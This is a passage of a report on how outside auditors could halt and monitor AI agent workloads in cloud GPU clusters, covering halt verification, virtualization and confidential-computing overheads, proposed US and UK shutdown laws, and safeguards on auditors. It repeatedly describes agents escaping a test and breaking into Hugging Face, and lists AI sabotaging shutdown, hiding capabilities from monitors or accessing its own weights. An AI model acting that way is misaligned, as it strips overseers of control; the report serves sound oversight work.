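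The NCSC addressed organizations that build or operate agents, so its advice gives an outsider no way to stop them. But it also recommends running agents, their supporting services and the model on separate systems where possible, which would help an outside auditor too. If the example cluster were separated this way, the auditor could stop the agents without interrupting customers' access to the model. On a mixed cluster, cutting the network would stop the agents but also cut off customers.

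A halt can also harm people unconnected with the problem. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything running in it. The company that shuts it off risks legal claims and angry customers, so it may hesitate unless it is also liable for the harm caused by waiting. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a widely used model could disrupt other companies' work overnight.

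These drawbacks are a strong reason to prepare narrow halts in advance. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports advice from Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, to list all agents, give each workload its own identity and use the cloud's existing controls to revoke access. An auditor can then stop one group of agents without interrupting the others. If an agent is unlisted or has stolen another's identity, this doesn't help, and the auditor may need a broader halt.

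Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, expects emergency shutdowns at different layers to help with some problems but not all. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* quotes her as saying that some AI systems may run on computing power outside American jurisdiction, or entirely on their own. Systems running entirely on their own are still mostly hypothetical, but anyone outside that jurisdiction with suitable hardware can already download and run an open model.

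### Checking that a halt took effect

A tenant can make a workload look halted by refusing to answer requests while its GPUs continue to work. The auditor should therefore compare evidence from several layers:

- The operator's list of machines should show no running instances in the account, and none that started after the order.
- Network taps or cards should record no traffic from the servers, apart from any connection the auditor has allowed.
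- The power supply should show that consumption has fallen.
- All 1,024 GPUs should be where the records place them, so that none is working in another machine.

Power readings are much more useful if the servers are off than if they are idle. Idle GPUs in the example cluster would draw roughly 170 to 220 kilowatts, or 20–25% of their peak. One server that kept computing would add about 5 kilowatts, which the auditor could easily mistake for normal variation. If all the other servers were off, that server's power draw would stand out.

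The auditor could measure the delay by placing harmless test agents among the tenant's own. Each would send the auditor a message every second, and the last message would show when that agent lost its connection. The test agents would have to look like ordinary ones, or the tenant could stop them promptly and leave the rest running. Occasional rehearsals on a few randomly chosen servers would show whether the controls still worked after software updates.

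The auditor also needs to know why the agents stopped. During the Hugging Face attack, a large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI began its shutdown, and METR could not determine why. A halt order sent at that moment would have appeared to work even if it had no effect. Servers should therefore return a signed confirmation that names the order they carried out, and the auditor should compare it with the physical evidence.

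Inspectors could go further and visit the building. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort between rival governments, each could switch off or disconnect its AI chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would give strong evidence about those chips but would end all useful work on them. However, Barnett thinks it may be infeasible to prove that nobody has kept a copy of the weights, even when the owner has deleted them all.

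An auditor should keep looking for some time after a halt appears complete. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still needed six more days to find the last version of the model, which was handling little traffic. A search limited to busy machines could have missed it.

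## What the added layers cost in performance

An auditor may never need to halt a workload, but the tenant pays for the monitor every second it runs. For a monitor that uses a hypervisor, the simplest estimate counts VM exits, because a processor core does nothing for the guest while a hypervisor handles one:

share of time lost = exits per second × exits generated per original exit × time per exit

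Suppose each of the guest's virtual processors causes 1,000 exits a second, and each exit takes 2 microseconds. With one hypervisor, the guest loses 2 milliseconds of every second, or 0.2% of its time. If nesting turns each exit into 20, the loss rises to 4%. If the whole workload slowed by that much, the example cluster of 1,024 GPUs would lose the equivalent of about 41 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1.1 million a year.

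The multiplier varies widely. *Using SMT to Accelerate Nested Virtualization* puts it at two or more, and in the Turtles experiments it ranged from 13 to about 31. The total time per original exit is easier to measure, and in the example it is 20 × 2 = 40 microseconds. Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found that the `cpuid` instruction took about 100 processor cycles without a hypervisor, 2,600 with one and 58,000 with two, which is 20 microseconds on their 2.9 GHz processor. Handling a device interrupt in the middle hypervisor took about 66 microseconds.

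Exits take less time on newer processors. *Janus* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,002 cycles, or 5 microseconds at 3.2 GHz, for an exit that required no work from the middle hypervisor. At 1,000 exits a second, these measurements give a loss of between 0.5% and 6.6%, so the assumed 4% is plausible but probably high for simple exits on a recent machine.

The formula also leaves out some of the slowdown. Each switch between guest and hypervisor displaces data from the processor's caches, and the guest then runs more slowly until it has fetched that data again.

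### Why a busy GPU hides some of the cost

Exits delay the server's processors, but with passthrough a GPU keeps running the work it already has. Suppose a processor needs 2 milliseconds to prepare a job that takes the GPU 10 milliseconds. If the processor prepares each job while the GPU is running the previous one, losing 4% of its time to exits raises the preparation time to about 2.08 milliseconds, and the GPU never has to wait.

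An agent has less opportunity to overlap its work. If it spends 10 milliseconds running program code and then waits 10 milliseconds for the model, the same loss makes the cycle about 2% longer. Work with heavy input and output slows down more, because each network packet or disk request may cause an exit. At 20,000 exits a second and 40 microseconds each, the hypervisors would take 80% of the processor's time.

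GPU-bound work usually loses little performance, but large training runs are an exception because one late server holds up all the others. Suppose each step takes 100 milliseconds and each server has a 1% chance of delaying it by 1 millisecond. A single server would lose 0.01% of its time on average. With 128 servers, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%, so the run loses about 0.72% of its time. A test on one server could therefore greatly underestimate the slowdown across the cluster.

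### What a second hypervisor has cost in tests

The Turtles experiments ran two ordinary programs on a single processor core. One compiled the Linux kernel, and the other was a standard test of Java business software, where a higher score is better.

| Setup | Time to compile Linux | Java score |
|---|---|---|
| No hypervisor | 324 seconds | 90,493 |
| One hypervisor | 355 seconds | 83,599 |
| Two hypervisors | 406 seconds | 77,065 |

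Ben-Yehuda and colleagues summarized the overhead as 6–8% for common workloads. The second hypervisor reduced the Java test score by 7.8%, which is within that range, but it made compiling Linux take 14.5% longer. Compiling still took 10.3% longer with their modified middle hypervisor, which avoided most of the extra exits.

These percentages compare two hypervisors with one. A tenant that currently rents bare metal would be adding both, so compilation would take 25% longer and the Java score would fall by 15%. In 2013, Spillner and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown with a web application. The first layer lengthened response times by 17% and the second by a further 52%, for a total of about 78%.

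The network tests matter more to an auditor who wants to record agents' traffic. Without a hypervisor, the Turtles machine used 20% of its processor core to fill a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. A nested guest with direct access to the network card used 60% to fill the same connection. When the middle hypervisor provided a virtual card, which the auditor needs for logging, the figure rose to 92%.

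Those extra cycles would be impractical for traffic between GPUs, whose connections are hundreds of times faster. Agents need far less bandwidth. If 1,000 agents each send one 10-kilobyte request per second, they produce 80 megabits per second in total, or 10 megabits per second for each of the 8 servers that might be reserved for agents. A virtual card for agent traffic should therefore use little processing power, even by 2010 standards.

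Memory can be the largest source of slowdown. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nesting barely slowed programs that mainly calculate, but made some memory-heavy ones up to a hundred times slower. Much of this slowdown occurs when a guest first uses a page of memory, because both hypervisors have to update their tables. In Lai and colleagues' own test, with KVM at both levels, this took 57,840 cycles, or about 18 microseconds.

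A server with 2 terabytes of memory has about 490 million pages of 4,096 bytes. Setting them all up at that speed would take almost 2½ hours of processor time, or about a minute and a half if 100 cores shared the work perfectly. With 2-megabyte pages, setup would take only 17 seconds of processor time if each page took as long as before. A model server that runs for weeks does this setup only once, but a tenant that starts a fresh virtual machine for every agent task repeats it each time, although each of those machines is small.

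Tracking which memory pages have changed between snapshots also slows the guest. Lai and colleagues timed a program that modified 8 gigabytes of memory in a nested guest. The program took 2.4 seconds normally and 6.5 seconds while the lowest hypervisor intercepted writes to track the changes.

Tracking from inside the guest can be even slower. Bitchebe and Tchana tested two standard Linux methods on a program that only wrote to memory. When they tracked 1 gigabyte of memory, the program took more than four times as long with one method and almost 16 times as long with the other. Few real programs write so intensively, but an auditor should still take such snapshots only occasionally.

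### Faster nesting and what the auditor gives up

Several research groups have made nesting much faster, usually by changing which hypervisor handles an event. An auditor has to check whether a faster design still passes the relevant events to the auditor's hypervisor.

*Optimizing Nested Virtualization Performance Using Direct Virtual Hardware* (Lim and Nieh, 2020) describes a design in which the lowest hypervisor provides virtual devices directly to the nested guest. It reports speeds close to those of a machine without virtualization, and performance more than ten times better than ordinary nested KVM on real applications. But requests that go straight to the operator's hypervisor bypass the auditor's, which can then no longer log or refuse them, though that is much of the reason for adding it.

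*Accelerating Nested Virtualization with HyperTurtle* (Ben Zur, Krebs and colleagues, 2025) describes moving selected parts of the middle hypervisor's code into the lowest one, where they run without a switch between layers. This made one kind of memory fault five times faster to handle and reduced the startup time of isolated containers by up to 27%. In exchange for this speed, the auditor, who could still write the code, would have to trust the operator to run it faithfully.

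In Janus, the middle hypervisor handles the guest's processor events by itself, and the lowest one manages the guest's memory. A switch between the guest and the middle hypervisor takes 2,700 cycles instead of 16,002. Lai and colleagues, most of whom work for Alibaba Cloud or Ant Group, report that a cloud service already uses Janus to process streams of data, with less than 5% overhead compared with ordinary containers. Janus is the most attractive of the three designs for an auditor because processor events reach the auditor's hypervisor without passing through the operator's.

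A protective layer beneath the operator's hypervisor, as in CloudVisor, can also be fast. Mi, Li and colleagues report in *(Mostly) Exitless VM Protection from Untrusted Hypervisor through Disaggregated Nested Virtualization* that a later version of CloudVisor had negligible overhead, even with heavy input and output. In some tests it was faster than an ordinary hypervisor because it caused fewer VM exits. That version protects guests but doesn't inspect them, so an auditor who added inspection would have to measure the overhead again.

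### Tracing and sharing a GPU

Recording GPU requests on the host seems to slow programs only slightly. Belkhiri and Dagenais ran six programs in a virtual machine that used a laptop chip's graphics processor through Intel's GVT-g. Tracing the requests slowed the programs by 1% on average and 2.3% at most. The baseline was the same virtual machine without tracing, so these figures don't include any slowdown from virtualizing the GPU.

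Sharing the GPU reduced performance much more. One program took 27 seconds when its virtual machine had the GPU to itself and 59 seconds when a second, idle virtual machine was attached. GVT-g reserved half of the GPU's time for the idle machine and didn't reassign it. An auditor who wants to control a tenant's GPU through time slots should therefore make sure that the schedule doesn't reserve time for idle virtual machines.

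### Confidential computing with one GPU

Attesting a whole AI service usually requires confidential mode on both the processor and the GPU. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects performance when serving Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, using Intel's confidential virtual machines and one NVIDIA H200. The baseline was an ordinary virtual machine whose GPU had confidential mode switched off.

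| Measurement | Smallest workload tested | Largest workload tested |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput overhead | 62.8% (1 request at a time) | 35.0% (64 at a time) |
| Extra time between tokens | 73.9% (1 request at a time) | 35.2% (64 at a time) |
| Extra delay before the first token | 38.3% (32-token prompt) | 11.2% (1,024-token prompt) |

If each token takes 35% longer, the GPU produces about 26% fewer tokens a second, not 35% fewer. The two results for 64 requests therefore agree only if the throughput overhead was calculated as a percentage of the slower, confidential machine's speed.

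EnclaveX adds a separate attestation of the AI program, which Schambach and colleagues found had no measurable effect on speed. Their baseline was a machine already in confidential mode, so a buyer who read only that result could miss nearly all of the performance loss.

Small workloads slow down the most because every transfer between the guest and the GPU needs encryption and extra copying, however little data it carries. Suppose these steps add 3 milliseconds to each round of token generation. If the GPU computes for 5 milliseconds to produce one token for one user, the round takes 60% longer. If it computes for 9 milliseconds to produce a token for each of 64 users, the round takes 33% longer.

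Larger models would probably lose less than this one did, at least on a single GPU, because they spend more time computing. Intel and AMD have developed ways for devices to use a confidential VM's memory directly, which would avoid the extra copies, but Schambach and colleagues say NVIDIA's GPUs don't support these methods yet.

Attesting the virtual machine and its GPU took 1.16 seconds, with the checking software running on the same server to avoid network delays. An auditor who repeated this every ten minutes would keep the attestation software busy about 0.2% of the time.

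### Why several GPUs suffer more

GPUs that share a model exchange data constantly, and confidential mode has to protect those exchanges too. If the GPUs can't use their direct links, the data must go through the server's memory. On an H100, that route has about a seventh of the direct links' bandwidth, and encryption slows transfers further.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink, the direct links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports tests on four B200s in one server, with encryption on and off. Encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 11–18%, depending on which part of the GPU carried them out. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long with encryption on.

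Training relies heavily on an operation called all-reduce, in which the GPUs add up their results and each receives the total. Its speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. The paper lists this as a 10% loss, but the drop between those speeds is 16%. If all-reduce takes up 20% of each training step and nothing else runs at the same time, this slowdown makes the step about 3.7% longer. If it takes up 40%, the step is 7.4% longer. Training software often overlaps communication with computation, which would reduce the delay.

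The fourfold delay for small writes is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, often on different GPUs. Suppose a write normally takes 2 microseconds and the model makes two in each of its 60 layers. Encryption would add 6 microseconds to each of the 120 writes, or 0.72 milliseconds per token. That is 3.6% of the time if a token takes 20 milliseconds, and 14% if it takes 5.

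### The costs in GPUs

These results are easier to compare as numbers of lost GPUs, though the estimates come from very different machines. Each assumes that the whole cluster slows as much as the small system in the test or example.

| Added layer | Assumption | Equivalent loss from 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One hypervisor | 1,000 exits a second, 2 microseconds each | 2 |
| Nested hypervisor, simple exits | 1,000 a second, 5 microseconds each | 5 |
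| Tracing GPU requests on the host | 1% slower, as on the laptop chip | 10 |
| Encrypted links during training | All-reduce takes 20% of each step | 37 |
| Nested hypervisor, device interrupts | 1,000 a second, 66 microseconds each | 68 |
| Confidential mode during inference | Each token takes 35% longer | 265 |

The last row probably overstates the loss for a large model, but the ranking is still useful. Confidential mode could easily slow a workload more than a nested hypervisor does, because it directly slows communication with the GPU, while the nested hypervisor's exits mostly affect the CPU.

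### Costs outside the benchmarks

Logs take up space long after a program finishes. In the tests by Belkhiri and Dagenais, the size of a trace depended mainly on how many requests the program sent to the GPU. One program produced 1.8 megabytes in 13 seconds. At that rate per GPU, 1,024 GPUs would produce about 12 terabytes a day. The contents of the agents' requests would need less space. At 10 kilobytes a second for each of 1,000 agents, they would take up 864 gigabytes a day, or about 26 terabytes a month.

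The auditor's software also takes memory away from the tenant. If it reserved 32 gigabytes on each server, the cluster would lose 4 terabytes in total. That is only 1.6% of the memory on a server with 2 terabytes, and the GPUs' own memory isn't affected. Software that keeps several snapshots would need to reserve much more.

Engineering costs are harder to predict. Janus changed 1,662 lines of code in the lowest hypervisor, 3,702 in the middle one and 264 in the guest's operating system. In an audited cloud, these layers belong to the operator, the auditor and the tenant respectively, so an update by any of them could require new tests for all three. The operator might also hesitate to maintain a modified hypervisor for a single audited customer.

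For agents, delay may matter more than lost throughput. If a proxy adds 5 milliseconds to each outside request, a task with 200 successive requests takes one second longer, which few users would notice. If an AI model takes a second to check each request before releasing it, the same task takes more than three minutes longer. The auditor should therefore save the slow check for actions that are hard to reverse.

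### The missing measurements

None of these tests reproduces the setup an auditor would want in the example cluster, with a nested hypervisor on every server passing eight GPUs through to the guest. The Turtles and Janus experiments had no GPUs. The EnclaveX tests used one GPU and the Blackwell tests used four, but neither had an auditor's hypervisor between the cloud operator and the guest.

Adding the separate results together wouldn't give a reliable figure for the combined slowdown. Passthrough should let most GPU work bypass both hypervisors, which suggests a small loss, but a rare delay on one server could hold up all 128. Confidential mode makes the loss even harder to estimate because its extra data copying uses the same processors that handle VM exits.

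A useful test would run the same training job with and without the auditor's hypervisor, first on one server and then on 8, 32 and 128, and record the slowest steps as well as the average. It should also include a bare-metal run and repeat the measurements with logging and occasional snapshots on. A separate test with agents should measure the delay to each request, because agents could become noticeably slower even while all the cluster's GPUs stayed busy.

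## Who may order a halt, and what limits the auditor

An auditor that can reliably stop all 128 servers in the example cluster still needs the right to do so. That right can come from a contract with the tenant, a contract with the cloud operator, or a law that applies whether or not either company agrees.

### What a contract can give

The tenant can agree to run the auditor's monitor, share its logs and accept a halt in listed circumstances. TechTarget advises companies that buy AI services to consider asking for powers of intervention in their contracts before regulation requires them. The tenant's agreement is hard to enforce in an emergency. If the tenant refuses to stop, the auditor can go to court, but a judge may take days to act. The tenant also often pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year.

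A contract with the cloud operator gives the auditor controls that the tenant can't override. But the operator has also promised the tenant a service, and may breach that promise if it halts the workload at an outsider's request. All three parties therefore need to agree on who may request a halt, what evidence is enough and how long the halt can last.

A tenant also has contracts with its own customers. A legal commentary on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let it suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits the service or providing it becomes materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Those two grounds would cover a government order but not obviously a private auditor's request, so a tenant should add such requests to its grounds for suspension before accepting one.

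### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the US government used export-control law against two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the action to 12 June. According to Mondaq, the government feared that people could use Mythos to find and exploit security flaws in other systems. It directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled access for everyone.

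The government sent its order to the developer, Anthropic, which carried it out. A cloud operator could have switched off the machines, but it couldn't have applied the order as written because it doesn't know the nationality of Anthropic's users. Anthropic didn't know either, so it applied the restriction to all users.

The order dealt with dangerous users, not with an AI system acting on its own. As written, it left Americans free to use both models, and it would have done nothing about an agent that had already copied itself to another company's servers.

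### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to give the government a more direct power to halt AI models. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" relied on an export law to stop Anthropic's models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a US House bill, would apply to AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about 33 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 GPUs running for 139 days. The example cluster would take 3.7 years to use that much. The bill would cover a company only if it also offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial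 uses are exempt. The bill would not cover a cloud operator that only rents out machines, but it might cover one that sells access to a model through its own service.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users or selected accounts, and shut the system down. Lieu's office says companies would also have to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill's text lists throttling only among the graded measures that the department must consider requiring. The others are disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

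The department could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
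- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The developer or operator lost control, for example because the system changed its safety restrictions or gained access to its own weights without permission.

Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The developer would carry it out, and Anadolu Agency notes that the department would get no direct access to the developer's servers. The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site or the telemetry. An outside auditor with its own network taps or power readings could supply much of the evidence for this check.

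Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for some time. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

The bill exempts all four kinds of incident if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers only systems that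 a company offers to third parties.

H.R. 9917 doesn't fit the Mythos and Fable case well either. The bill requires an incident to have already happened, whereas the government acted against those models because of what people might do with them.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations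 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organizations to assess AI companies, WLRN reports. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor's findings might lead to a halt, but the assessor couldn't order one. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, was rewriting it in November, and the other, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes.

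### The British proposal to shut down data centres

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the proposal with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members.

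Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, maintain a secure channel for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent it from happening again. If an operator broke these rules, the minister or a person the minister had designated could turn systems off directly. That person could in principle be an outside auditor.

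This approach doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, but a whole data centre may serve thousands of unrelated customers. The clause also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Like the American bill, it might therefore miss an unreleased model that escaped from a test.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said companies were responsible for their products' safety and that any further measures would have to be proportionate.

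The point about other countries is convincing for a model that runs abroad, but much weaker for an attack launched from a British data centre, because turning off the machines there would stop at least that part of the attack.

The UK government has since sought more power to investigate. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

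| Measure | Who gives the order | Who carries it out | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | US government | Developer | Used against Mythos and Fable in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Developer | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Developer | Under revision |
| British shutdown amendment | Government minister | Data centre operator | Opposed by the government |

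According to Mondaq, the EU's AI Act already gives some European authorities a related power, to order the withdrawal of a high-risk AI system in certain circumstances, though it is unclear how they would enforce such an order against a system hosted outside the EU.

### Arguments over mandatory shutdown

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that no law guarantees that the largest developers can stop their own systems, a point Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes in the statement from Lieu's office. OpenAI's difficulty in stopping its own agents in July supports this argument. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that customers will trust AI with more important work if developers can show that they control it.

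Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is evidence of support for making companies keep an off switch, but not necessarily for letting Homeland Security decide when to use it.

Critics worry about how a shutdown would affect businesses that depend on a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping them running. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients, runs compliance checks and sends out contracts. The firm might cope without the agent for a few days, but a shutdown lasting weeks could be disastrous.

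Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports a national shutdown power but told ITPro, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Britain's dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. Civo would benefit if British customers moved to domestic suppliers, but the suspension of Mythos and Fable, which cut off British users without notice, gives his warning some force.

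The case for requiring companies to keep a tested off switch is stronger than the case for giving any particular official the power to use it. A company needs the switch even if it alone decides when to use it. Giving an official that power also requires confidence in the official's judgement, information and independence.

### What audits and embedded evaluators add

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from short audits that rely heavily on the developer's statements to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An auditor at a higher level sees more and relies less on trust, but gains no right to stop anything. The strongest sanction it can impose alone is to refuse to endorse the developer's claims, which matters only if customers, insurers or a regulator require an endorsement.

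Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he also committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

To overrule the decision to continue testing after the June alert, an evaluator inside OpenAI would have needed a halt control or the company's advance agreement to obey a request to stop. Access alone would not have been enough. A weaker promise could still help, such as requiring the company to pause when an evaluator objects until a senior executive gives written reasons for continuing.

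### When the auditor causes the harm

An auditor that can inspect many developers' systems may hold secrets from all of them. Reading a guest's memory can expose customers' conversations and passwords, and a copy of the model's weights may be worth billions of dollars. One of the auditor's employees could sell this information, or an intruder could steal it if the auditor has weaker security than the companies it examines.

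The power to halt is also valuable to people who would misuse it. A criminal who obtained it could demand payment for restoring a service, and a competitor could interrupt a rival's product launch. An employee who knew a halt was coming could bet against the company's shares. If one auditor supervised most large developers, someone with a single stolen credential might stop them all at once.

Governments may press an auditor either to order a halt or to avoid one. Mondaq reports that US technology companies want a law with objective and transparent rules, free from the political pressure that can influence export controls. It also warns that national security is becoming harder to distinguish from economic protectionism. Conversely, an auditor that depends on government contracts may hesitate to stop a company that the president has praised.

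Liability affects the auditor's decisions even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a mistaken halt costs *C*, failing to halt a real attack costs *H*, and the probability that an alarm is real is *p*. Halting has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a mistaken halt costs $1 million and a missed attack costs $20 million, the auditor should halt once the probability of an attack exceeds about 5%. If the auditor had to pay the full $1 million for a mistaken halt but would bear only $2 million of the harm from an attack, it would wait until the probability reached about 33%. If it never paid for mistaken halts, it would have little reason to ignore even a weak alarm.

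A contract or law could protect an auditor that follows the agreed procedure in good faith, while insurance or a shared fund compensates the tenant. The British amendment would let the High Court award compensation to a data centre operator, but only after officials had intervened over a suspected breach of the rules. H.R. 9917 has no compensation provision.

### Safeguards on the auditor's power

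The auditor can reduce the risk of theft by collecting less data. Its software can analyse prompts inside the tenant's protected environment and release only alarms, so the auditor doesn't need to store customers' conversations. It can also give the halt credential to staff who don't investigate alarms and have no access to the weights.

Requiring two people to approve a halt gives further protection. Suppose three officials hold credentials, each has a 1% chance of having theirs stolen in a given year, each is available 90% of the time, and these chances are independent.

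| Rule | Chance that a thief can order a halt | Chance that enough officials are available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |

The second rule makes theft about 100 times less likely to succeed, but it would delay a genuine halt nearly 3% of the time. One official could therefore be allowed to throttle agents for 30 minutes, while anything longer or more severe would require a second official. As with Guillotine's administrators, the vote offers the most protection if the officials work for different organizations.

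Each order should state which servers it covers, what action to take and when it expires, and carry a unique number so that nobody can reuse an old order. An expiry time forces the auditor to review its decision, but restarting automatically when the order expires could release a dangerous agent, so a separate panel should then decide whether to extend the halt. H.R. 9917 sets no time limit for an emergency order.

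A tenant also needs a quick way to appeal. Under the American bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five more days to answer. If it didn't answer, the appeal would fail. The order would stay in force throughout, so the company could go a week without service before the first decision. Rent alone for the example cluster would be about $516,000 for that week. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The British amendment would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

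The auditor should keep a tamper-evident log of its own actions, including every search of the tenant's data and every halt order. The log should also record which alarms the auditor dismissed and why, since a dismissed alert preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The auditor can send the latest link in the log's hash chain to the tenant and the operator.
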